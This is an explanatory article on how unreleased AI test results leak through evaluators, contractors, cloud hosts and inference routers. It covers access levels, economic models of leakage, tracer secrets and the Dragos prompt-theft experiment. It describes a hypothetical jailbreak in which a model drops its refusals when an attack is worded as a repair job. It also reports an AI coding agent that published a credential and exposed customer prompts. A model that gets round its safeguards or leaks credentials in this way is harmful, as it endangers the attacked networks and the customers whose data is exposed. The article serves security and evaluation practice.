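# How contractors, auditors and partners leak unreleased AI test results, and what limits it

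## Who holds unreleased test results and who should not see them

Before releasing an AI model, developers do much of the testing themselves and also bring in outsiders to check it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to GPT-4, launched in 2023, and describes three forms. Outside laboratories run their own tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviewers examine the company's test methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their profession. Governments test models too. Britain has had a dedicated institute since November 2023, and in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds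 another group with access, the security researchers and companies that use the models for defence.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. A pre-deployment result is anything learned by testing a model before release, including scores, transcripts (the full record of the testers' prompts and the model's replies and actions), the weaknesses that testers discover and the conclusions they draw. A holder is anyone who can read any of this information, and an ordinary test creates more holders than one might expect.

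### The path of one result

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks and gives a third-party evaluator early access to test how well it can break into computer networks. The evaluator runs the model against 50 simulated company networks, and the model gets into 31 of them. Several of the 50 transcripts show that the model stops refusing to attack once the tester words the request as a repair job.

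Before the evaluation began, the developer already held sensitive information, including its launch date and the results of its own tests. It shares some of this with evaluators, as OpenAI did when it gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model and selected internal results. The developer also receives the evaluator's test tasks, because the model runs on its servers. Its engineers can read those tasks unless the two sides agree that nobody keeps logs, as they have in this case.

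Few people inside the evaluator should see the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation generate and see its outputs. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows which model it is. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar practice at Britain's AI Security Institute, with a named list of staff for each group, one code name for the company and another for the test. Suppose six researchers at the invented evaluator are on the list.

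Those six may not know whether a break-in on a simulated network would work on a real one, so the evaluator pays a penetration tester, someone who attacks networks with their owners' permission, to read 12 of the successful transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes specialist knowledge as what outsiders most commonly add to a developer's own testing, and gives experienced attackers of computer systems as an example. The penetration tester does not need the total score, the developer's name or the launch date. But the 12 transcripts contain the repair-job trick, and anyone who can open the tester's laptop can read it.

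The files are stored on rented computers, and whether the computers' owner can read them depends on who holds the decryption keys. METR keeps documents in Google's office software and encrypts certain sensitive ones so that only authorised machines can open them. This is especially sensible because METR has studied Google's most capable internal models, along with those of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

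The draft report then goes to managers, outside advisers and the developer. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The AI Security Institute has its research directors and external advisers comment on a draft before testing starts, when it describes the method and the expected form of the results but contains no scores. The Institute does this to save time and improve quality, but it also means that advisers at that stage have no results to leak.

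| Holder in the invented case | Can read | Cannot read, or has no need to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's testing and release staff | Launch date, internal results, later the draft report | The 50 test tasks |
| Evaluator's six researchers | Tasks, score, all transcripts, launch date | The model's internal workings |
| Penetration tester | 12 transcripts | Total score, developer's name, launch date |
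| Cloud host | Encrypted files | Their contents |
| Managers and advisers checking the draft | Score, conclusions, excerpts | Full transcripts |

### Why each part is sensitive, and to whom

Different parts of a test result must be kept from different people. The repair-job trick, for example, must be kept from attackers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what evaluators can come to hold: ways around a model's safeguards, gaps in the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and transcripts with hazardous details about subjects such as specific pathogens. A stolen transcript of the trick is worth much less if the developer fixes the trick before launch, but details about a pathogen stay dangerous.

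Rivals can use the score to judge how far ahead the developer is and in which direction it is moving. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access. They put evaluation data and results among the lowest risks overall but rated them high for accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgement, which they label indicative, but the combination is plausible because nobody can rebuild a model from its test results, and the results are far easier to mislay than the model.

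Traders are interested in release dates. METR restricts information about when an evaluation takes place and whose model it concerns, and its staff policy warns against some easily overlooked slips: showing a revealing event name on a meeting-room display, forecasting on a public prediction market about something the forecaster may know from work, or saying that METR does *not* have access to a certain model, which lets a listener narrow down what it does have. Until recently, anyone who heard that an outside test had begun could often have guessed the release date to within days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested the final version shortly before launch, and Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

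People bet on such dates. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which retells a WIRED report, 13 newly created accounts placed more than $309,000 in bets in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. OpenAI also dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, though it did not disclose the trades. The bets that analysts flagged were on launches and leadership changes, and none is known to have been based on a test result.

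The developer should not see the test tasks. A model that has been trained on the questions can score well without having the skill, or look safe without being safe. This can happen without any intent to cheat if logged prompts end up in training data. Scale AI, a data company, built a test of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem with the US government's AI testing centre. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular test, so Scale kept the data from the models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google let outside organisations test one of its Gemini models in August 2026 inside a cryptographically sealed environment. Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, and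 the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

The draft report has to tell the developer about the repair-job trick so that the developer can fix it, but a full transcript would also reveal the test question, because it describes the network that the model attacked. The AI Security Institute says it still has to work out with companies how much to share for them to trust the results and act on them without learning its full method.

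Evaluators with several clients raise a different worry, because their staff can unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that AI companies have the same fear about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer. Sometimes the public is also excluded. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the US testing centre had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

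### Depth of access and METR's four categories

How much an evaluator can give away depends partly on how far it can see into the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, but nothing inside the model.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data.
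- White-box access opens the whole system, including the signals passing through the network and the gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust it.

The evaluator in the invented case has black-box access. With grey-box access, it could learn secrets the developer never shared, because a skilled tester can infer details of the model's size and design from its output probabilities. White-box access carries the greatest risk, but the developer need not give the evaluator a copy of the model. It can offer many of the same tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

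In a later post about its security, METR (2026) sorts the company data it works with into four categories by sensitivity. The data includes credentials as well as documents, since a stolen key to a model is as useful to a thief as stolen transcripts.

1. *Published* data is already public, such as transcripts and evaluation results that METR has released.
2. *Generic model access* covers unpublished results and transcripts from public models, for example a new version of METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, worked out on older models. It also covers the keys that programs use to reach public models.
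3. *Sensitive model access* covers results and outputs from private models, and any that include reasoning the developer hides from users. The keys to such models belong here, as do keys to models without their usual safeguards.
4. *Highly sensitive information* covers a company's designs and training processes, its release dates and its internal incidents.

The result of 31 out of 50 and its transcripts belong in the third category, and the launch date belongs in the fourth. METR ranks the date as more sensitive than a transcript that shows how to talk a model into an attack, so it seems to order information more by commercial damage than by danger to the public. METR calls the scheme simplified.

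An item can also change category, as when METR publishes a transcript and it moves from the third to the first. In one sample clause that OpenAI has made public, outputs of a "non-public" model are confidential, and a model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Releasing the model can therefore lift that restriction, but it still covers results from versions that are never released. More outsiders are also gaining access to the fourth category. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators allow assessors to receive source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

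### Leaks, permitted disclosures and near misses

Information leaks when it reaches a party that its owner or the rules meant to exclude, whether through intent, carelessness or an intruder. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) obtained a draft announcement of an unreleased Anthropic model that described a cautious rollout and significant cybersecurity risks. The draft also claimed "dramatically higher scores on tests" than any earlier model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported. This comes close to a leaked test result, but no evaluator or contractor was involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* traces the leak to Anthropic's own content management system, which made uploaded files public by default and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents.

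An authorised disclosure is a release that a contract, a law or the owner's consent permits. METR's report on GPT-5 is an example, since OpenAI reviewed it before METR published it.

Whistleblowing can be either an authorised disclosure or a leak. A whistleblower reveals information to expose wrongdoing or danger, usually against the owner's wishes. Suppose the penetration tester learns that the developer has told a regulator its model cannot break into networks, and sends the regulator the 12 transcripts. If a law protects such reports, this is an authorised disclosure whatever the contract says. Otherwise it is a leak with a public-spirited motive, and the tester carries the legal risk. Selling the same transcripts to a rival would be a leak in either case.

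A near miss exposes sensitive information, or nearly does, without known access by an outsider. In May 2026, for example, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer left some private-model outputs reachable, but METR believes the attackers probing its systems never saw them. Because this definition depends on known access, an organisation with poor logs may record a near miss where a better-equipped one would have found a leak.

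There are few known cases to which these distinctions can be applied. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents and that no comprehensive framework exists for reporting them publicly. None of their examples is a leak of evaluation results. In one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the complete model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a contractor had left open a folder of training material, with guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's models.

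Unreleased test results may seldom leak, but the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of that. Anyone can find a leaked model on a file-sharing network, whereas a rival who has read a leaked score has every reason to say nothing.

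## Why delegation creates leaks: models and expert judgement

Few cases are known, so much of the reasoning about these leaks starts from theory. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, and cannot fully watch its work. Here the principal is the developer that owns a pre-deployment result, and the agent is the evaluator that holds it. If the result leaks, the developer bears most of the loss, but the evaluator is the one that has to prevent the leak by employing security staff, working more slowly and following awkward rules about who may talk to whom. The developer cannot observe that care directly, nor can it infer care from a year without a leak, because the evaluator may just have been lucky.

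In an invented example, a leak would cost the developer $10 million and, if someone traced it to the evaluator, would cost the evaluator $500,000 in lost work. A better security system costs $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. That cut is worth $200,000 a year to the developer but at most $10,000 to the evaluator, so an evaluator that considered only its own finances would not buy the system. The developer could write a penalty into the contract, but the system would pay for itself only if the evaluator stood to lose at least $2.5 million from a traced leak. If the developer could trace only one leak in four, that figure would rise to $10 million, which a small nonprofit may not have.

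Something like this happened at METR in March 2026, but it involved model access, not test results. An attacker stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. One of several reasons METR gives for not noticing sooner is that the developer had provided the credits for free, so spending had no natural ceiling.

### Selling a client's secret

A holder can also misuse information on purpose. In *Poaching and the Misappropriation of Information*, Clemons and Hitt (2004) call it poaching when a firm receives information for a job, then uses it outside that job for its own gain and at the client's expense. They distinguish this from shirking, which means putting in less effort than the client wants. A client can often reduce shirking by measuring the work or tying pay to the outcome. Poaching is harder to control because using information does not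 use it up, and the holder cannot give it back when the contract ends. In one of their examples, an insurer hires an outside firm to administer its accounts. The firm could pick out the most profitable customers and sell their names to competitors, and the insurer would have trouble finding out.

Poaching also requires someone who can put the information to use, as an attacker could at once with the repair-job trick.

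*R&D Outsourcing Contract with Information Leakage* (Ho, 2007) models a firm that hires a contractor to find a cheaper way of making its product. Only the contractor learns whether the research worked, so it can report failure and secretly sell the method to the firm's one rival. If it reports failure, the firm cannot tell whether the contractor was idle, unlucky or disloyal.

In Ho's model, a firm's profit is (a − 2c + r)²/9b, where c is its own cost per unit, r is its rival's, and a and b describe demand. Take a = 100 and b = 1, and let the discovery cut the unit cost from 40 to 10. Without the discovery, each firm earns 400. If only one firm has it, that firm earns 1,600 and the other earns 100. The firm that commissioned the research therefore gains 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 from it. The rival would pay up to 1,500 to be the only firm with the discovery, because it would otherwise earn 100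 against a competitor with lower costs. To keep the contractor loyal, the commissioning firm would have to match an offer of 1,500, although the discovery is worth only 1,200 to it.

Ho concludes that no contract between similar firms can be both profitable and leak-free. With a single contractor, neither a share of the revenue nor a fine for disclosure changes this. Hiring two contractors and paying each based on its performance relative to the other can help, because the firm is then more likely to identify a contractor that leaks.

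Clemons and Hitt are much warier of adding suppliers. More suppliers means more chances for one to poach, each may feel pressure to do so before the others, and the client finds it harder to work out which one was responsible. Their disagreement with Ho is smaller than it looks, because betrayal in Ho's model requires a false report of failure, which the firm can check against the report of a second contractor doing the same job. But an evaluator can deliver an honest report and sell a copy of it. Hiring a second evaluator would help a developer catch a doctored result, but it would do little to detect that a result had been copied, and it would add another party that holds the results.

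### One evaluator, several rivals

A rival that is already a client of the contractor may not need to approach it for leaked information. *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* (Baccara, 2005) models contractors that learn each client's technology and can pass it on by selling it or leaking it involuntarily. Management consultants, the main example, spend months inside a company and later sell "best practices" compiled from many clients, with the names removed.

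In Baccara's model, clients who fear leaks hire the same contractor, even though it also works for their competitors. A single contractor charges more for the clients' information than competing contractors would, so fewer firms buy it. But if contractors have no control over what they know, technologically advanced firms never outsource, and only less advanced ones do.

Several major AI developers use the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the same four weeks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR also lists Amazon as a past partner. This is probably because few organisations can do the work, but the overlap creates a risk of leaks whatever the reason. METR has since gained deeper access at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have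 roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, although the model's architecture remains off limits. Reuters also reported that, in October 2026, developers and evaluators were discussing a measure that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, but it would not cover what they remember from previous clients.

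These models probably make evaluators look less trustworthy than they are. An evaluator that sells one developer's secrets risks losing every other developer as a client, and a nonprofit may care more about its mission than about what a rival would pay. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. If betrayal were as profitable as it is in Ho's model, those arrangements probably would not have lasted.

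But the fact that firms keep outsourcing does not prove that leaks are rare. Lai, Riezman and Wang, in *Outsourcing of innovation*, find that when nobody can monitor or verify leakage, an owner may still do best to outsource under a contract that it expects to result in leaks. A developer that keeps returning to the same evaluator may trust the evaluator's security, or may have decided to tolerate some leakage.

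### Counting the holders

The length of the access list matters even if every holder is honest. Suppose that each holder has a chance p of leaking a secret in a given year. The chance that one holder keeps it is 1 − p. If the holders' failures are independent, the chance that all n of them keep it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 2% chance (p) of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 21.5% with 12 holders and 7.8% with four. The 2% is invented because nobody has published a leak rate for AI evaluators, so the example is useful only for comparing the two lists.

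Some holders are also more careful than others. If three of the four each have a 2% chance of leaking and the last has a 15% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 20%, almost as high as for 12 holders at 2% each. Removing the worst holder can therefore do more good than removing several average ones. Each holder's chance of leaking may also rise as the list grows. Clemons and Hitt expect the danger to grow faster than the number of suppliers, for the reasons of pressure and blame described above. If a longer list raised each holder's chance from 2% to 3%, the chance of at least one leak among 12 holders would be 30.6%.

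The formula's weakest assumption is that holders leak independently, because holders share systems. Suppose four developers each send results to a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 2% yearly chance of a breach. The chance that at least one developer loses its results is 7.8%, and the chance that all four do in the same year is about one in six million. If all four instead use the same evaluator, which keeps everything in one database with the same 2% chance of a breach, the chance of any loss falls to 2%, but every breach exposes all four developers. The average number of developers exposed per year is 0.08 in both cases. Sharing a system makes leaks rarer and larger. It may also raise the chance of a breach above 2%, since a database with four developers' secrets is a better target than a database with one.

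Shared storage also makes filing mistakes more serious. METR's near miss with private-model outputs in May 2026 required both the bug in the transcript viewer and a filing mistake, in which someone had put data from sensitive models into a dataset that was supposed to contain none. Neither error alone would have made the sensitive data reachable by that route. The hackers probing METR's systems around that time appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models.

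### Leakage by inference

A secret can get out without anyone passing it on. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator has early access to a certain model, and asks the evaluator. The evaluator always says "no comment" when it has access. When it doesn't have access, it says "no comment" half the time and otherwise denies having it.

In 100 such situations, the evaluator has access in 30 and says "no comment" in all of them. It lacks access in the other 70 and says "no comment" in 35. So 30 of the 65 refusals come from an evaluator that has access, and on hearing "no comment" the reporter should raise the estimate from 30% to about 46%. Written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, this is

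(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The reporter can also ask again. If an evaluator without access decides afresh each time whether to deny having it, three refusals in a row raise the reporter's estimate to 77%. If an evaluator gives the same answer whether or not it has access, the estimate stays at 30% however often the reporter asks. This is the reason to give staff standard responses to sensitive questions, as METR does, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

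An evaluator that gives a uniform answer can never deny a false rumour. A uniform answer also protects only against direct questions. METR asks its staff not to say in passing that no developer has a model that comes close to doing a certain task. Someone who tests unreleased models may be summarising the results when they say this, whereas most people would only be giving an opinion.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

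None of these models was built for AI testing. The most detailed expert judgement on AI in particular comes from a taskforce study that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published in May 2026 with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted experts individually. The 39 participants included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some from the leading developers. The study covers outside evaluators' access to closed AI models, whose weights the developer does not publish, and leaves out testing by government regulators.

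The taskforce defined seven categories of security risk and added weaponisation as a possible outcome of the others. It then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. One kind is access to "evaluation data and results", which is close to "pre-deployment results" as used in this reference but also includes the test material.

| Risk | What happens | Rating for evaluation data and results | Reason |
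|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Not rated | |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Medium | Results show what the model can do and where development is heading |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Low | Same as above |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
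| Accidental exposure | A human or technical error lets information out | High | Sensitive findings and methods become visible |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an evaluator's keys or passwords | Medium | The keys may open the evaluation systems |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorised period | Not rated | |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Low | The evaluators' analysis of threats could help attackers choose targets |

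Access to evaluation data and results is among the least risky kinds of access overall, along with sending prompts to a model. Its high rating for accidental exposure is consistent with this, because "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. For accidental exposure that is nearly true by definition, since an evaluator cannot mislay results it never received. The rating does not mean that evaluators often mislay results, or that much harm follows when they do. By comparison, permission to change a model's internals is rated high for four threats, namely manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and access persistence.

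The overall ranking does not strictly follow the individual ratings. Access to a model's configuration, such as the standing instructions it receives before a user's prompt, has no high ratings, yet the taskforce does not place it among the least risky kinds of access. The ranking must therefore rest on general judgement rather than a count of high ratings. That is reasonable, because a leaked score can do far less harm at worst than a tampered model, but another group of experts could order the list differently. A low overall rank also gives only limited assurance that leaking a particular result is safe. Hurel and colleagues warn that evaluation data can help an attacker bypass safeguards, so a leak that does little harm by itself may be the first step in a worse attack.

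The taskforce based its ratings on research, public incidents and the experts' views, and some of the threats it rated are hypothetical. The ratings don't measure how often leaks happen, because the taskforce had no count of leaks or of the evaluations in which one could have happened. The 39 participants commented on successive drafts of the same matrix, so they do not count as 39 independent votes. The matrix gives a single label for each combination and does not show how far the participants disagreed. Google's support and the presence of developers' staff are another reason for some caution, because developers decide how much access evaluators get.

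Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, instead recommend classifying threats by the attacker's organisational capacity and by whether the harm is intentional, so that safeguards match the threat. A state intelligence service and a forgetful contractor could both expose the same transcript, but a defence against one may not stop the other. They list the theft and manipulation of models, as well as data theft, among the threats to remote evaluations. Neither study shows how often these threats occur, and Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data from real evaluations to test and correct their ratings.

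## Measuring leakage: planted secrets and statistical studies

Holders of confidential information often don't know they have leaked it, and those that do know seldom say so. Researchers therefore measure leakage by planting false secrets to see who uses them, or by searching company data for the patterns that leaks would produce.

### How a tracer works

A tracer, also called a canary, is a unique planted secret whose later use shows which holder leaked it. Suppose the invented evaluator wants to know whether the 12 transcripts it gave the penetration tester stay on the tester's laptop. It could proceed as follows:

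1. Create a secret that nobody could guess and nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as the password to an online account with nothing in it.
2. Put the password in the tester's copy of the transcripts and nowhere else. The transcripts describe break-ins on company networks, so one more login would look natural. If the six researchers' copies are to carry tracers too, each gets a different one.
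3. Set the account to record every attempt to log in.
4. When someone tries the password, look up whose copy contained it.

The use of a tracer password is strong evidence of a leak because it has almost no innocent explanation. Suppose 1,000 holders each have a tracer, 100 of them leak during the year, and thieves try 40 of the leaked passwords. Suppose also that the alarm goes off by mistake for one in 10,000 of the holders who did not leak. If a holder's alarm goes off, the chance that this holder leaked is about 99.8%. But about 960 holders have silent tracers, and 60 of them leaked, so a silent tracer lowers the chance that its holder leaked only from 10% to about 6%.

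A visit to a planted link may show only that a machine processed the text, because some software opens web links automatically, for instance to scan them for viruses. An attempt to use a planted password is less likely to happen by accident.

The tracer shows which copy leaked, but not who stole it or how it got out. The tester may have sold the transcripts or lost the laptop that held them. The person who uses a planted secret may not be the one who stole it, either. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that handed out fake keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. One machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon's AI service. A few days later, a similar attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoy servers.

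A planted secret that nobody has used may still have been stolen. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys in 300 software packages and published the packages on eight public sites, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 packages, automated scanners used every AWS key within 15 minutes. Keys to OpenAI's models were used in small bursts and then not at all for several weeks. About a month after the last package was published, one of these keys received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied its account. Two weeks of monitoring would have missed this theft, which was the most expensive. The researchers suspect that thieves had checked the keys and held them for resale.

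A tracer can also stay silent because it is the wrong kind. Each package carried a hidden alarm that would go off if someone ran it, but none went off in the first round because the scanners searched the files for keys without running anything. An owner who relied on those alarms would have concluded that nobody had touched the packages, even though thieves had used all 100 AWS keys. Because the decoys were public, the study measures how fast thieves pick up an exposed key and not how often holders expose one.

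Both problems are worse for test results. A thief who wants computing power will try a stolen key, but a rival who wants to know how many networks a model broke into can read the score, such as 31 of 50, without trying the planted password.

### The Dragos experiment

The largest test of this kind in AI tracked what happens to prompts after a customer sends them. HD Moore, creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit and now chief research officer at the security company Dragos, published it on 19 November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports planting secrets in two million prompts and finding three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, puts the number of prompts at nearly two million, sent between July and November.

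Many customers reach a model through a router, such as OpenRouter, rather than through the company that made it. The router accepts requests for many models and forwards each one to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers. Some requests also pass through resellers. Each of these intermediaries may be able to read the prompt.

Each of Dragos's prompts contained unique web links and login details, including AWS keys that worked but opened an empty account. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use proved that someone had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up that prompt's model and route. To identify which company on the route was responsible, it would need to compare routes. For example, if prompts sent through companies A and B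 leak, while those sent through A and C do not, suspicion falls on B.

Attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, the earliest in mid-July, and according to Constantin none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours they tried some of the keys, looked for further credentials and attempted to add their own users to the accounts. AWS received tens of thousands of requests that used the keys, but this count reflects how active the attackers were, since one stolen key can produce thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts went through the same machines, and Dragos is almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

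Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Dragos also found US-based providers passing prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link ended up in a company's internal chat in China.

Customers had often chosen "zero data retention", a setting that should have prevented this because the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened planted links days after Dragos had sent them with the setting on. It also describes a link first opened from China after 24 days. A late visit shows that somebody kept the text, but not that the provider broke its promise. An intruder could have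 copied the prompt as it arrived, or the provider could have forwarded it to a company that had made no such promise. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

### Confirmation from the providers

Several companies' own statements support the findings. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary, so the figure is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method for regular use.

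The same announcement links to notices from three providers, each with a different cause:

- Together AI's *Security event* (2026) tells customers about leaked prompts from June and July. The company had kept samples of prompts for software testing, and its AI coding agent published a credential that opened the store, as Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains.
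- Phala reported that an attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*.
- Novita had no intruder. A routing error sent some requests for models made by the Chinese company MiniMax to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

These may not be the three breached providers or the three that OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO names them as the removed companies, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had still not identified those companies on 1 December, and Novita's error does not fit the description of a break-in.

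Together AI's case also shows that catching a small leak can take many tracers. The stolen samples contained five decoy credentials, presumably from this experiment, in which Dragos sent nearly two million prompts across many services. A customer who had planted a single tracer would probably not have detected the leak.

For the same reason, dividing 200 stolen keys by two million prompts does not give a leak rate. Dragos could count only the leaks in which someone used a tracer. The stolen prompts also came in clusters, as with the shared database in the earlier calculation, because an attacker inside a server takes everything that passes through it for a few hours. Dragos also did not choose its routes to match those a typical customer would use, let alone an evaluator.

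### What evaluators can take from it

Dragos tracked invented secrets in prompts sent to public services, not evaluation results. An evaluator normally reaches an unreleased model through the developer, with no reseller in between. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pre-deployment results have leaked by this route.

They could, though, because evaluators also use public models. The invented evaluator might run its 50 tasks on several older models for comparison. If it did so through a cheap reseller, it would be sending out its held-out test questions, the tasks it keeps from the developer, and one of the intermediaries might be an AI company that trains on the prompts it receives. The evaluator might also ask a public model to read the transcripts and judge whether each break-in succeeded. The prompt would then contain the unreleased model's transcripts, including the repair-job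 trick. An evaluator could leak the results this way even if it guarded its access to the unreleased model perfectly.

It may not be able to find out who would receive them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, Dragos used error messages and requests for images to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

Moore's advice to customers includes buying directly from a major provider, running models on their own machines, planting their own tracers, and filtering passwords and keys out of prompts before sending them. Filters would do little for an evaluator, because they detect text in the format of a key, and a transcript is ordinary prose. Of these measures, only running the grading model in-house removes all the intermediaries, but it costs more and rules out the best closed models.

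### Shared auditors

A tracer cannot detect know-how that an evaluator's staff may carry from one developer to another. Economists have studied a similar problem among financial auditors, who see the confidential accounts of competing companies. Criminal cases show that individual auditors have passed on clients' secrets, but not how common this is.

In *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice* (2015), Aobdia examined whether rival companies use the same auditor. Rivals have good reason to, because audit firms specialise by industry and the specialist knows the business best. But Aobdia found that companies with more proprietary information to protect were less likely to share an auditor with a rival. This seems to conflict with Baccara's model, in which clients who fear leaks gather at one contractor. The difference may be that Baccara's contractor can profit openly from what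 it knows, while an auditor is bound to secrecy and has no open market for the information.

Aobdia's result is evidence that companies fear leaks, but they can fear leaks that never happen. They may also avoid a rival's auditor for other reasons, such as wanting the auditor's full attention.

Takeovers allow a closer look at whether information leaks through auditors, because the buyer would benefit from knowing what the target's auditor knows. *Shared auditors in mergers and acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Litov and colleagues, 2016) compared takeovers of public companies where the buyer and target had used the same audit firm before the deal with those where they had not. Nearly a quarter of the deals had a shared auditor. In those deals, the buyer paid a smaller premium over the target's market price, especially when the same local office had audited both companies. This is consistent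 with information about the target reaching the buyer through the auditor.

A more innocent explanation is that an audit firm applies its own habits to every client's accounts, so a buyer with the same auditor may find the target's published figures easier to interpret. Cai, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) lean towards this explanation in *Common auditors in M&A transactions*. They found that investors reacted better to deals with a common auditor, and they attribute this to lower uncertainty between the two companies. The local-office result doesn't settle the matter, since companies that share an office are usually in the same city and may know each other anyway. A smaller premium suggests that the seller lost something, which is harder to explain by clearer accounts alone. But auditors were not assigned at random, and companies that share one may be alike in ways the data does not record.

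Nobody could run such a study on AI evaluators today. The takeover studies rely on many deals, while METR's risk report covered only four developers. With so few pairs to compare, researchers could not distinguish even a strong tendency to pass on information from chance.

### Breaches that involve a third party

Breach statistics have much larger samples. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, meaning cases where data reached someone unauthorised. Of these, 30% involved a third party, up from 15% a year earlier.

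The 30% figure is less informative about evaluators than it appears, because Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly enough to include flaws in software that the victim bought from a supplier. If a hospital loses records because of a faulty firewall, the firewall's maker may count as the third party even though it never held the records. The figure combines such cases with those in which a third party loses data it held, such as a penetration tester losing 12 transcripts.

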